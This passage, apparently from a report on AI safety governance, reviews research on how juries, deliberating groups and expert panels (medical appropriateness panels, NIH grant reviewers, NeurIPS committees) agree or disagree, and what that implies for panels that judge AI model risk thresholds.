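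The awards were systematically higher than the medians. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. Schkade and colleagues attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry": arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. On a bounded scale of how severely to punish, the juries polarized in the usual way, with high ratings rising and low ratings falling.

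The researchers found that deliberation made awards even more erratic than individual jurors' figures. Multiplying every award by the same amount would not have had this effect, because two juries hearing the same case would have stayed equally far apart in proportion. The median of six people's figures should vary much less from jury to jury than one person's figure does, so discussion seems to have more than cancelled the benefit of having six jurors.

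The mock juries mostly agreed on how badly a defendant had behaved, but they had trouble turning that judgment into dollars, on a scale with no upper limit and few reference points. A safety panel would have the same trouble if a company asked it how many deaths a model might contribute to. Scales with a description for each level should help, although Anthropic's three chemists had one and still disagreed widely. Unlike with real juries, nobody had to pay the mock juries' awards.

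Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city met separately to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within the groups grew less varied, even when people gave them anonymously, and the gap between the cities widened.

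The researchers had deliberately assembled like-minded people, so the experiment shows that discussion can enlarge differences that come from a group's composition. It doesn't show that two groups from Boulder would have moved apart. Both would have become more liberal, so they may well have ended up close together. Similarly, if a company always recruits its panels from the same few institutions, those panels might agree with one another and still differ from anyone else's.

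### Seeing other people's answers

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how far people would follow others who gave no reasons. Eight people matched a line on one card to the line of equal length on another, but seven of them were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Under this pressure, the remaining participants erred 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% when people judged alone. They still gave the right answer in most rounds, but they could see the lines for themselves. A reviewer who depends on a colleague's summary of a long test log has less evidence of their own to judge by.

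In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of twelve, to estimate quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students were paid for accuracy and answered each question five times in a row. Between attempts they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing.

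When students saw others' answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's average got no closer to the truth. The true figure tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, or outside it, so the range became a worse guide. The students nevertheless became more confident. In a published reply, the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that individual answers did improve, as wild guesses moved towards the middle. That helps someone who has to rely on one member's answer, but not a company that can average the members' private answers.

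A larger experiment also found that the average estimate improved. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. In decentralized networks, each person saw the average answer of four others before revising. In centralized networks, everyone saw one central person's answer.

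The decentralized groups' averages moved closer to the truth. Under DeGroot's model, the averages would have stayed the same if everyone had equal influence, but people whose first answers were more accurate revised them less and so had more influence on the others. In the centralized groups, the average moved towards or away from the truth depending on the central person's answer. A panel whose members wait for the chair to speak is probably more like the centralized groups.

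Network shape doesn't fully explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, because they had no central member either. There were fewer Zurich groups, and they were smaller, which may have hidden a modest gain.

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) describes an experiment similar to the Colorado one, but about facts instead of policies. Groups made up entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans estimated figures on which the parties tend to disagree. After people saw the estimates of others in their own party, both parties became more accurate and the gap between them shrank. In the Colorado experiment, by contrast, like-minded groups moved apart after talking about policy. The experiments also differed in whether people met and whether they heard arguments, so it's unclear from these two experiments which difference mattered.

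### Eight worlds with the same songs

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether different groups would judge the same material the same way. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", in which visitors could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

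Different songs became hits in different worlds. Each world had hundreds of visitors, so chance differences in who they were could not have mattered much. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, 1st in one world and 40th in another. Popular songs also got a larger share of downloads than they did when people chose independently. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made other people's choices harder to overlook, success became more unequal and less predictable.

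Songs that independent listeners liked best still rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those in between. If safety panels behave similarly, the choice of panel matters little for models that are plainly harmless or dangerous, and a great deal for models near a threshold. The comparison is loose, because musical taste has no right answer and the visitors never explained their choices to one another. It is closest for panels whose members see a running tally of votes or enter their scores one after another in a shared document.

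### Facts that only one member knows

A panel may also go wrong because its members never discuss the decisive evidence. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour one option, while all the facts together favour another. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was best on the full evidence. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When the information was divided so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's merits, about 18% did.

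Suppose that three reviewers all know the same three reassuring facts about an AI model, and that each also knows two alarming facts that the others don't. Everyone starts with three reassuring facts against two alarming ones, although the panel as a whole has six alarming facts. If a member has probability p of raising any fact they know, a fact that k members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

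If each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, each shared fact has a 78% chance of coming up, and each unshared fact only 40%. On average, the reviewers hear about 2.4 reassuring facts and 2.4 alarming ones, so the evidence sounds evenly balanced even though alarming facts outnumber reassuring ones two to one. All six alarming facts come up in only one meeting in 250.

Chance also makes the outcome vary. In this example, panels discuss more alarming than reassuring facts in 36% of meetings, more reassuring than alarming facts in another 36%, and equal numbers of each in the rest. If two identical panels with the same knowledge met separately, about a quarter of the time one would discuss more alarming than reassuring facts and the other would do the reverse.

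The arithmetic assumes that members raise facts regardless of which side they favour, and real groups do worse. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) describes an experiment in which almost no group chose the clearly best candidate. Members mentioned the strengths of the candidate who won and the weaknesses of those who lost, and withheld facts that pointed the other way. Their comments helped the group agree but added little to what it knew.

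*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. This is one of the better-supported findings about small groups, but experimenters create hidden profiles on purpose, and nobody knows how often they occur naturally.

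Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing Groups*, showed members of small medical teams different versions of a patient interview and asked each team for a diagnosis. Facts that everyone had seen came up earlier and more often in discussion than facts that only one member had seen. The teams also made worse diagnoses when the correct one depended on those unshared facts.

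Giving every panel member the same file removes one source of hidden profiles, but not all. The engineer who ran a test may remember that it crashed twice, and a biologist may know that a step that looks trivial on paper usually fails in the laboratory. If the file is several hundred pages long, members may also have read different parts of it closely.

### Why deliberative polls come out differently

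The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to find out what citizens would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them briefing materials with arguments from competing sides, and bring them together in small groups led by moderators. The groups discuss the issue and question experts who disagree with one another. Participants then answer the survey again in private, and the groups do not have to reach a joint verdict.

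Small groups in deliberative polls polarize little, if at all. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, examined how each group's opinions changed on each issue in 21 of these polls, a total of 2,601 combinations of group and issue. It found no routine or strong polarization. If anything, groups moved slightly towards the middle, and their members became only slightly more alike.

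Opinions can still change a great deal. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that at one of Fishkin's events, support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried that the immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, and during the discussions they heard evidence against both beliefs.

Colorado Politics calls this depolarization, but *Knowledge through social networks* points out that researchers use "polarization" both for people's opinions moving apart and for a whole group's opinion moving to an extreme. The change among Republicans is a shift in the opinions of one party's followers, taken across all the small groups. The analysis by Luskin and colleagues is more relevant to panels because it follows each small group separately.

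Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways: the members are mixed, outsiders supply many of the arguments, a moderator runs the discussion, and the group doesn't have to agree on a verdict. Sunstein attributes the lack of polarization in these polls to participants receiving claims on each side instead of having to produce all the arguments themselves. Other experiments help separate the possible causes.

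Mixed membership itself has a large effect. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups split about evenly between two opposing camps on an issue. Discussion brought the camps much closer together. The groups also polarized, but much less than the camps converged. If social comparison had been the main force, the camps should have moved apart.

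How a discussion is run seems to affect whether a like-minded group polarizes. In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä placed Finnish citizens in like-minded or mixed groups to discuss immigration, with briefing materials, moderators and discussion rules. The like-minded groups did not polarize, and opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with other opponents. In *Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019), Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund compared like-minded groups with and without such rules and found that the rules reduced polarization.

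The effect of not requiring a group verdict is harder to assess. Nearly all of Stoner's groups shifted towards risk when they had to be unanimous, while fewer than half of the private opinions did, which suggests that requiring a verdict adds to the shift. But private opinions also became more extreme in Colorado, so asking for private answers at the end is not enough to prevent polarization.

Balanced briefing also makes judgments depend on the briefing materials. If those materials can change opinions a great deal, a slanted version could mislead every group in the same way. A safety panel's equivalent of the briefing is the file, which the company's own staff usually write.

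### AI moderators

Software can now do some of a moderator's work, and its instructions appear to make a difference. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI moderators in online discussions of Dutch climate policy. One summarized the conversation and looked for common ground. The other used profiles drawn from a survey of more than 12,000 people to find a viewpoint nobody had raised, then argued for it with evidence. Sixteen students in groups of four discussed mandatory home energy improvements and more offshore wind power, with a different moderator in each of two sessions. Each session had five short rounds, and the AI intervened in every round.

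Fewer students moved further in their group's initial direction, and more kept their original position, when the AI raised missing views than when it looked for common ground. The common-ground AI tended to leave people closer to the group's leaning. Neither AI was noticeably better than the other at moving people against that leaning. The experiment is tiny, and because every group had an AI, it can't show whether the common-ground moderator made polarization worse or just failed to prevent it. Still, many human chairs also sum up where people agree and propose a compromise, as that moderator did.

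*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger experiment that also used an AI to look for common ground. The AI drafted a statement from the written opinions of a small group, then revised it after the members criticized it. Over 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and groups were less divided afterwards. That was the aim, since a widely acceptable statement on a political question is valuable in itself. On a safety panel, less division would be progress only if the members had also become more accurate, or if separate panels had moved closer to one another.

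### Experts judging technical evidence

These findings are more likely to apply to a safety panel when none of its members can prove the answer. On factual questions, groups often move towards the one or two members who know the answer, even when outnumbered, and Sunstein cites evidence that discussion then makes groups more accurate. But groups have also polarized on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level Sodom lies, presumably because nobody could settle the matter. Threshold decisions involve both kinds of question. A reviewer can show colleagues that a test made a model look weaker than it is by counting refusals as failures, but nobody can prove in the same way that the model's help to an amateur is "significant". On that second question, a safety panel is more like the Colorado groups or the mock juries.

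Groups appear to polarize less when they are well established and know the type of problem well. Panels on AI risk often have neither advantage. A virologist who has spent twenty years judging experiments may never have judged how much a chatbot would help someone else carry one out. Even people used to making weighty decisions can polarize. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, notes that judges sitting together have taken more extreme courses of action than their initial preferences would suggest.

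Most of the experiments also involved strangers who met once, while members of a company's safety committee are colleagues. Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2025), in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, studied new students at Sciences Po, a French university that assigns them almost at random to short-term groups before their courses begin. Belonging to the same group narrowed political differences between students and led to more friendships. The researchers estimate that a friendship reduced the difference between two students' opinions by 40% of a standard deviation. The study measured political opinions rather than judgments of test results, but people who work together every day may well influence each other's views of a model before they meet to discuss it. In that case, even ratings collected privately just before the discussion would not be independent.

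## Parallel expert panels given the same cases

Medical and scientific researchers have run most of the experiments in which separate expert panels judged the same material. These experiments show how often a second panel gives the same answer. In several, the researchers also recorded ratings before and after discussion, so we can check whether discussion increased agreement between panels or only within them.

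### The RAND/UCLA method

In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to measure how often patients had unnecessary operations and how often they missed necessary ones. Randomized trials often didn't exist or didn't cover the variety of patients that doctors see, so the researchers combined the published evidence with the judgment of an expert panel. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps.

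Staff first summarize the research on a procedure and write a long list of scenarios, each describing one kind of patient. A scenario for heart surgery might describe a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, and specify which arteries are diseased, how well the heart pumps, the stress test result and the risk of operating. The experts, typically nine, receive the summary, the scenarios and a definition of every term.

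Each expert first rates every scenario alone at home, from 1 (the expected harms of the procedure greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), ignoring cost. An expert who thinks the two roughly cancel out, or who can't judge, gives a 5. The experts then meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each has a sheet showing their own ratings and the distribution of the whole panel's ratings. They focus on the scenarios they disagreed on, reword any that are unclear, and rate everything again individually. The moderator doesn't push for consensus, because the second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding.

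The procedure counts as inappropriate for that kind of patient if the panel's median rating is 1 to 3, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and appropriate if it is 7 to 9. It also counts as uncertain if the panel disagrees, whatever the median. A stricter category, "necessary", covers procedures that doctors must offer.

RAND has defined disagreement in several ways, according to *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*. Under one rule, a panel disagrees if at least one member's rating is in the lowest third of the scale and at least one is in the highest third. Another rule discards an extreme rating first. If eight members rated a scenario 7 or above and the ninth rated it 2, the procedure would be uncertain under the first rule and appropriate under the second, so replacing one person could change the verdict under the first rule.

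The meeting makes members agree more. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, followed a Dutch panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons through two rounds on 1,126 scenarios. Agreement rose, and although most verdicts stayed the same, a significant number moved from uncertain to definite. Members could have cleared up misunderstandings or simply followed one another, and we can't tell which from a single panel.

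### Three panels on heart surgery and three on hysterectomy

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, repeated the whole process with parallel panels. Three panels of nine judged when to restore blood flow to the heart with bypass surgery or a balloon, and three more judged when to perform a hysterectomy (removal of the womb). Medical societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew each panel at random from these nominees while controlling the mix of specialties. Panels judging the same procedure therefore differed only in the chance selection of their members and in what happened when they met.

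Any two of the heart panels agreed in 94% to 96% of scenarios on whether the procedure was inappropriate, but the three-way kappa was only 0.52 because the panels rated few scenarios inappropriate. Together, the two figures imply that a panel rated roughly 55 of every 1,000 scenarios inappropriate, and that a second panel agreed on only about 30 of those, or just over half.

The heart panels agreed slightly less often on whether the procedure was necessary, in 92% or 93% of scenarios, yet kappa was 0.83. They judged the procedure necessary in many more scenarios, and a second panel would have confirmed roughly nine in ten of those judgments.

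Pairs of the three hysterectomy panels agreed on whether use was inappropriate in 88%, 70% and 74% of scenarios. Because each verdict was yes or no, any split left one panel alone against the other two, so these percentages can be used to calculate how often each panel was alone. The panels split on 34% of scenarios. One panel was alone on 22% of scenarios, and the others were alone on 8% and 4%. A health service that had convened only the panel that was most often alone could not have known how unusual its judgments were.

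Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's verdicts to patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion whose treatment counted as inappropriate varied twofold between panels, and the proportion whose treatment counted as necessary varied by 20%.

The paper calls the method "far from perfect" and advises against using its criteria alone to decide an individual patient's care, though they may be useful for comparing populations. *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) reviews the research on the method and is more favourable about using it to measure overuse and underuse. The two assessments are compatible. A panel that is too strict can still show that surgeons in one region operate unnecessarily more often than those in another, because it is equally strict about both. That strictness doesn't cancel out in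 a decision about one patient, or about whether one AI model has crossed a threshold.

### Eye surgeons and mixed panels

Shekelle's panels all had the same mix of specialties. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compares panels that did not all have the same mix. The three panels rated 2,894 scenarios for cataract surgery. One consisted entirely of ophthalmologists, the specialists who perform it. The other two included several specialties, and one of them worked by post instead of meeting.

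The ophthalmologists classed 0.4% of scenarios as overuse, or about 12, while the two mixed panels classed 6.6% and 7.3%, or about 190 and 210. Because there was only one panel of ophthalmologists, some of the gap may be due to its particular members, but the mixed panels were so close to each other that the difference in composition is probably the better explanation. The ratings don't show whether the ophthalmologists knew better what the surgery can do for unusual patients or overvalued their own procedure.

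The researchers also matched the records of 1,020 actual operations to the scenarios. The ophthalmologists and the mixed panel that met each judged 92% of these operations appropriate. They agreed so closely on actual patients because the scenarios that divided them seldom came up. The 1,020 operations fell into only 259 of the 2,894 scenarios.

The postal panel judged only 70% of the operations appropriate and rated 26% uncertain, while the other panels rated 7% or 8% uncertain. Its members may have been more hesitant. But the Dutch heart panel also gave more verdicts of "uncertain" before it met than afterward, so the lack of a meeting may have contributed.

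### Four online panels on a definition

Khodyakov and colleagues (2011), in *Conducting Online Expert Panels*, asked experts about the meaning of a term rather than about medical scenarios, which describe patients who get better or worse. The term was "continuous quality improvement", used loosely for efforts to improve health care, and the question was which of 11 features define it. Khodyakov's team randomly assigned 119 researchers and practitioners to four panels of 19 to 40 people, balancing the two professions. Members rated each feature, saw a summary of their panel's ratings, discussed them anonymously online for a week, and rated again. A feature counted as important if more than two-thirds of a panel rated it above 3 out of 5.

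Disagreement within panels fell in 36 of 43 judgments. Agreement between the four panels' final verdicts was modest, with a kappa of 0.36. The two larger panels agreed with each other somewhat more than the two smaller ones did (kappa of 0.38 versus 0.24).

That result is more worrying because the panels agreed with each other more before discussion than after it. Before discussion, all four panels gave the same verdict on seven of the 11 features, judging four important and three not. After discussion, they gave the same verdict on only five. Kappa, calculated the same way for both rounds, was 0.58 for the first verdicts and 0.36 for the final ones. Discussion thus seems to have increased agreement within each panel while making the panels less alike, as in the invented example of three panels of three.

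Eleven features are too few to be sure of this. A panel near the two-thirds threshold could change its verdict because one or two members changed their minds, and 13% of those who completed the first round didn't complete the last. Still, the four panels discussed the same list and showed no sign of converging on an answer.

### Four panels on the same grant applications

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set up mock US National Institutes of Health (NIH) panels to review funding applications. *Your comments are meaner than your score* reports that members of each panel came to agree with one another but not with the other panels. All 42 reviewers held NIH grants for cancer research, and a retired NIH official spread their expertise evenly over four panels of 8 to 12 people. Three panels met in person and one met by video. The applications came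 from a shared pool of 25 real cancer research applications with the applicants' names disguised, but not every panel received all 25.

In each panel, three reviewers read each application closely and gave it a preliminary score from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Following NIH practice, the panel discussed only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores, for about 15 minutes each. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and everyone else on the panel scored the application privately.

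| Krippendorff's alpha | Within panels | Between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The panels were about equally harsh before discussion, with average preliminary scores between 3.3 and 3.6. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 points to 1.31 after discussion, although the researchers had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together.

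#### Score calibration talk

Pier and colleagues filmed the meetings and looked for "score calibration talk", in which reviewers discuss what a score means. NIH gives each number a label, such as "outstanding" or "excellent", but deliberately leaves their meaning to expert judgment. Each panel therefore has to work out for itself how bad a flaw must be to move a score from 3 to 4. Reviewers explained their own scores 56 times and challenged a colleague's 15 times.

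A single remark from a chair can widen the gap between two panels' scores. Two panels gave the same application, which the researchers call Molloy, an average preliminary score of 3.0. In one panel, all three reviewers had settled on 4 when the chair remarked that the panel had raised "pretty serious concerns" for such a good score. All three then changed their scores to 5, a worse rating. The other panel's reviewers finished at 3.0, so the chair's remark accounts for half of the final two-point gap.

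Panels whose members challenged one another more often also changed their scores more often. The correlation was 0.98, but with only four panels that could easily be a coincidence. The panel with the most challenges, seven, also gave the worst average score, about 38 on NIH's final scale of 10 to 90, while the other three averaged about 32. The panels differed in more than harshness, which NIH could correct for by comparing each application with others from the same panel. The harshest panel gave its best score of the meeting, 20, to an application called Abel, and another panel gave the same application 50.

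#### How strong the result is

The evidence that discussion widened the gap between panels is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. If discussion had no average effect, a change this large would still occur about 5% of the time (p = 0.051). The gap widened for seven of the 12 applications, narrowed for three and stayed the same for two.

Each panel discussed only the half of its applications that it had initially scored best, which also distorts the comparison. If a panel scored an application too poorly to discuss it, that score is left out of the initial gap between panels. Four panels gave an application called Albert preliminary scores of 2.3, 5.0, 4.3 and 3.3, but only the first and last discussed it, so the analysis starts from a gap of 1.0 instead of 2.7.

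The scores in the paper give an average initial gap of 1.31 points for the 12 applications when every panel that scored them is included, the same as the final gap. This comparison overcorrects for selection, because the range tends to widen as more panels are included. The standard deviation is a fairer measure. Before discussion, it was typically 0.49 points among the panels that went on to discuss an application and 0.70 among all panels that had scored it. After discussion, it was typically 0.86. By this measure, selection explains roughly half of the apparent widening.

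The fall in alpha between panels has the same weakness. The starting figure of 0.23 covers all 25 applications, while the final −0.05 covers only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications, alpha between panels was already −0.01 before discussion, so it was close to zero throughout. This was partly because the applications were similar in quality, as NIH had funded all 25 either at once or after revision.

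The evidence that agreement rose within panels is much stronger. Counting only the discussed applications, alpha started at −0.22, so the increase was larger than the headline figures suggest. Some of the final 0.67 is due to an NIH rule that expects other panel members to score within the range the three reviewers announce, or to say so if they don't. But the reviewers reached 0.55 without that constraint. The experiment is therefore good evidence that discussion can create agreement within panels without creating any between them, but weak evidence that it makes panels disagree more with each other.

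The reviewers knew that no money depended on their scores, though most of those who answered a survey rated the meetings very similar or identical to real ones. Pier and colleagues also cite an experiment with genuine proposals that had a similar result. In it, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both judged the same 65 proposals to the Academy of Finland, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

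### Two committees for the same conference paper

The largest experiments come from NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. At least three reviewers score each submitted paper, read the authors' reply and discuss it, and a more senior researcher called an area chair recommends whether to accept it. In 2014, the organizers had two independent committees judge a random tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the outcome for 166 papers:

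| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Committees accepting papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The 23% counts as agreements 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the figure is 27%.

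The 2021 committees didn't know that a second committee existed, and their scores are a good test of whether discussion brings separate committees closer to agreement. The correlation between the two committees' average scores for the same paper was 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers talked, and 0.586 afterwards. Although reviewers had more information and had heard one another's reasons, their committee's average score was practically no better at predicting the other committee's.

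In 24 cases, one committee unanimously favored accepting a paper and the other unanimously opposed it. Someone who read only one committee's reviews would have seen no sign of doubt.

After releasing the decisions, the organizers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on. In 48% of responses, they called the paper a borderline case without real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some of the remaining disputes were about how much a contribution mattered. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The measured disagreement may be slightly too high, because for 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had scored the paper higher.

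#### Errors within a committee

Cortes and Lawrence modeled each 2014 score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. After correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores therefore came from personal opinion.

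They compare the correlation that the model implies, 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, with the 0.55 that they observed between committees. But 0.50 is the correlation between two single reviewers. Averaging three independent reviewers should cut the variance due to personal opinion to a third, so the committees' averages should have had a correlation of

1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75.

The observed figure is well below that. A likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee shared errors, because they had similar backgrounds or had influenced one another. The model doesn't separate shared errors from the quality of the paper. If shared error made up about a quarter of the model's quality term, the result would fit the observed correlation, and a committee of three would have an effective panel size of about two.

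Accepted papers with better scores also had no more citations seven years later than other accepted papers, though rejected papers with better scores did have more than other rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at recognizing poor papers but bad at recognizing good ones.

#### Later repeats

ESA, a smaller computer science conference than NeurIPS, ran an experiment of this kind in 2018, although Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements. Bast (2018), in *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, describes two committees of 12, matched for gender, seniority, continent and specialty, which each reviewed every submission. Communications of the ACM's *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* reports that the first discussion of each paper made the scores more objective, while further discussion had no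 measurable effect. This is the most encouraging result for discussion, but the conditions were unusually good. The field was close-knit, both committees followed the same detailed procedure, and the organizers followed up with members who stopped replying.

Huang used 134,912 published review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another machine learning conference. The estimates were between 20% and 25% from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. A check against NeurIPS 2021 suggests the method slightly underestimates disagreement, because it treats agreement that reviewers reached through discussion as a sign of the paper's quality.

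*APRES* (2026) repeated the NeurIPS comparison with language models in place of committees and found that the models disagreed less than humans did, especially when they came from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Models from one family probably share many of their mistakes, so their agreement may be weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between models from different families.

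### What each committee notices

The published reviews from NeurIPS 2021 help explain why equally qualified committees disagree. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the reviews of 298 papers into separate points and match those that meant the same thing. At least one committee had accepted each paper.

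Only 34% of the points that one committee's reviewers made also came up in the other committee, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. From the number of issues that only one or two people mentioned, the researchers estimate that a committee of three or four finds about 18% of what an unlimited number of similar reviewers would raise. Each committee was in effect judging a different sample of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The overlap was higher for general evaluations, such as that a technique was only a small advance, than for specific points that someone could check (40% against 31%). Two panels can therefore reach the same verdict for quite different reasons.

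The area chairs' decision notes were more likely to mention an issue when more reviewers had raised it. They mentioned 6% of the issues raised by a single reviewer, 27% of those raised by two, and 57% of those raised by three or more. Whether a criticism was correct had no detectable effect on whether the notes mentioned it.

Criticisms that both committees made were no more often correct than those that only one made. This result may not hold up, because the language model checked criticisms against the final published papers, not the versions that reviewers had read. If both committees complained about a missing experiment, the authors had more reason to add it, and the criticism would then look false. This could hide a real tendency for shared criticisms to be correct more often.

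### Which verdicts a second panel would repeat

The chance that a second panel repeats a verdict varies widely between these experiments. The table gives that chance for seven kinds of verdict. The figures are calculated from the published counts, except those for the heart and hysterectomy panels, which are calculated from agreement rates and kappas. The figure for "necessary" assumes that fewer than half of the scenarios received that verdict.

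| Verdict | Cases given this verdict | Kappa | Chance that a second panel agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure necessary | 34% | 0.83 | 89% |
| Feature important to a definition | 66% | 0.36 | 78% |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 36% | 0.51 | 69% |
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 6% | 0.52 | 55% |
| NeurIPS paper accepted (2021) | 23% | 0.35 | 49% |
| NeurIPS paper needs ethics review | 3% | 0.11 | 13% |
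| NeurIPS paper among the very best | 3% | 0.08 | 11% |

Rare verdicts are generally the hardest to reproduce. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewing the same papers flagged 23 and 22 of them for ethical concerns, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on whether to flag 96% of the papers, but almost all of these were papers that neither had flagged. They also chose 29 and 25 papers as deserving a talk or other special attention, again with only three in common.

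Rarity alone doesn't explain the poor overlap between NeurIPS reviewers' flags, since the heart panels also flagged few scenarios as inappropriate and agreed on about half of them. The heart panels had a shared summary of the research, precise descriptions of each patient and a definition of every term. The NeurIPS reviewers had to decide largely for themselves what deserved an ethics review, and the organizers blame the poor overlap on uncertainty about what to flag. A panel deciding whether an AI model would "significantly" help someone make a weapon faces similar uncertainty, and its alarming verdicts may also be rare.

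Panels agree less about cases near the middle of a scale than about those at either end. *Peer-review under review* (2018) used referees' scores from the European Southern Observatory to simulate pairs of six-person panels ranking requests for telescope time. When one panel placed a request in the best quarter, the other did so 55% of the time, and agreement on the worst quarter was also above half. Agreement on the two middle quarters was about 33%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Results for songs in the artificial music market followed much the same pattern.

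Panels probably also agree more when the evidence is strong. By the 1990s, randomized trials had compared bypass surgery with drug treatment for some of the sickest heart patients, which may be why panels agreed so well on when a heart procedure was necessary. Weaker evidence on hysterectomy could explain why the hysterectomy panels split on a third of scenarios. But none of the experiments varied the evidence while keeping the question the same, so the difference in agreement may come from the procedures themselves.

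The choice of members can matter more than any of this. Shekelle's panels came from one pool and had the same mix of specialties, but the share of patients whose treatment they called inappropriate varied twofold. In the cataract study, where the panels' professions also differed, the panel of ophthalmologists judged one of 1,020 operations inappropriate, the mixed panel that met judged about 19 inappropriate, and the postal panel about 36.

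## Records of drug, ethics and trial safety committees

Outside experiments, two committees rarely judge the same case. A regulator that has one committee's advice on a new drug doesn't usually ask a second, so nobody learns what the second would have said. Two historical accidents provide some of the missing evidence. In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed how its advisory committees vote. And for decades, researchers running one study at many hospitals often had to send the same plan to each hospital's ethics board.

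### The FDA's change of voting rule

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice on a new drug or medical device when the evidence is hard to judge. Members read a briefing book, spend most of a day hearing and questioning the manufacturer and FDA staff, discuss the product among themselves, and vote on questions such as whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA makes the final decision but usually follows the advice.

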